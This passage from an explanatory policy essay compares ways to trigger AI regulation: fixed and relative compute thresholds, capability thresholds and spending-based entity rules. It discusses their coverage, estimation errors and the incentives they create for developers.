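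Even the number of existing models above a compute threshold is uncertain, because many developers publish too little for outsiders to calculate training compute directly. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates it from test scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. When Epoch tested this method on Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, it estimated 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The true figure is 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts capability, because the method relies on that assumption.

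### Other triggers

Lawmakers could update the threshold, tie it to the largest training run, or replace it with a capability threshold or entity-based regulation. The table shows which models each trigger would cover.

| Model | Fixed line at 10^25 | Line at a tenth of the largest run | Capability threshold | Developer spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record-size model from a leading company | Yes | Yes | If it scores high enough | Yes |
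| o3-mini | Probably not | No | If someone tests it | Yes |
| ESM3 | No | No | If the test covers biology | Probably not |
| Mediocre model just above 10^25 in 2028 | Yes | No | No | Only if the developer is large |
| Small firm's cheap version of an old frontier ability | No | No | If someone tests it | No |

Updating the threshold is the simplest change. Erben and colleagues propose regular reviews, and the Commission included a review of the threshold in its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). The Commission gave lower priority to work on the systemic-risk criteria it would need to designate smaller models. Raising the threshold reduces the burden on ordinary models but misses more of the efficient ones. A threshold of 10^26 would have covered only two of the models for which Epoch AI gives a figure,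 Grok-3 and, more speculatively, Claude Opus 4.

A relative threshold keeps the regulator's workload steady without a political fight over every change. Kumar and Manning suggest fixing the line for three months at a time, so that developers know whether it covers them. But with a relative threshold, one company's very large training run moves the line for everyone. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which would have put the line at 4.6 × 10^25. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.4 × 10^25, would have fallen below it, although Epoch AI lists it among the state-of-the-art models of the period. Hooker would instead set the line at a percentile of the models released each year and combine several measures of performance into a risk index. This approach relies less on compute alone, but it loses the early warning that compute provides.

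A capability threshold targets the danger directly, and it is the only trigger in the table that could catch the small firm's model. But someone has to pay for the tests, and Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding them brings new duties. Such abilities may also emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure, and researchers still disagree about how to test for some of them, such as a tendency to deceive. Under the American order of June 2026, the government writes the cyber benchmark, but the framework is voluntary, so a developer that does not want to know its score can decline to take part.

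Entity-based regulation avoids the question of which model to count. In Ball and Ramakrishnan's example, the rules would apply to any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year or plans to in the current one. They compare AI companies to banks, whose behavior can make their products risky overnight, whereas a drug stays the same after it leaves the factory. Rules for the whole company could cover stolen algorithms, sabotage by employees and models used only internally. They could also cover combinations of models, such as a capable agent that lacks knowledge of pathogens and a weaker model that has it. That is close to Krier's point about groups of agents, as long as one large company runs the group. A firm that builds a dangerous system from other companies' models might spend far too little on research to be covered.

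This trigger would be easy to administer, since Ball and Ramakrishnan count only five to ten American companies at the frontier. But Ball himself argued in Hyperdimensional in 2024 that a threshold that rises with the frontier would do little for safety. It would cover only the largest companies, which already test their models seriously, while smaller ones would soon reach the same capability with less compute. The same objection applies to a $1 billion trigger, which would cover much the same companies. The 2025 paper supports starting with them anyway, because regulation should for now mainly help the public and the government understand new risks, and the largest developers know most about those. This doesn't address the risk from a small firm that, at Ho's tenfold rate, can spend $100,000 on compute for an ability that cost $100 million three years earlier.
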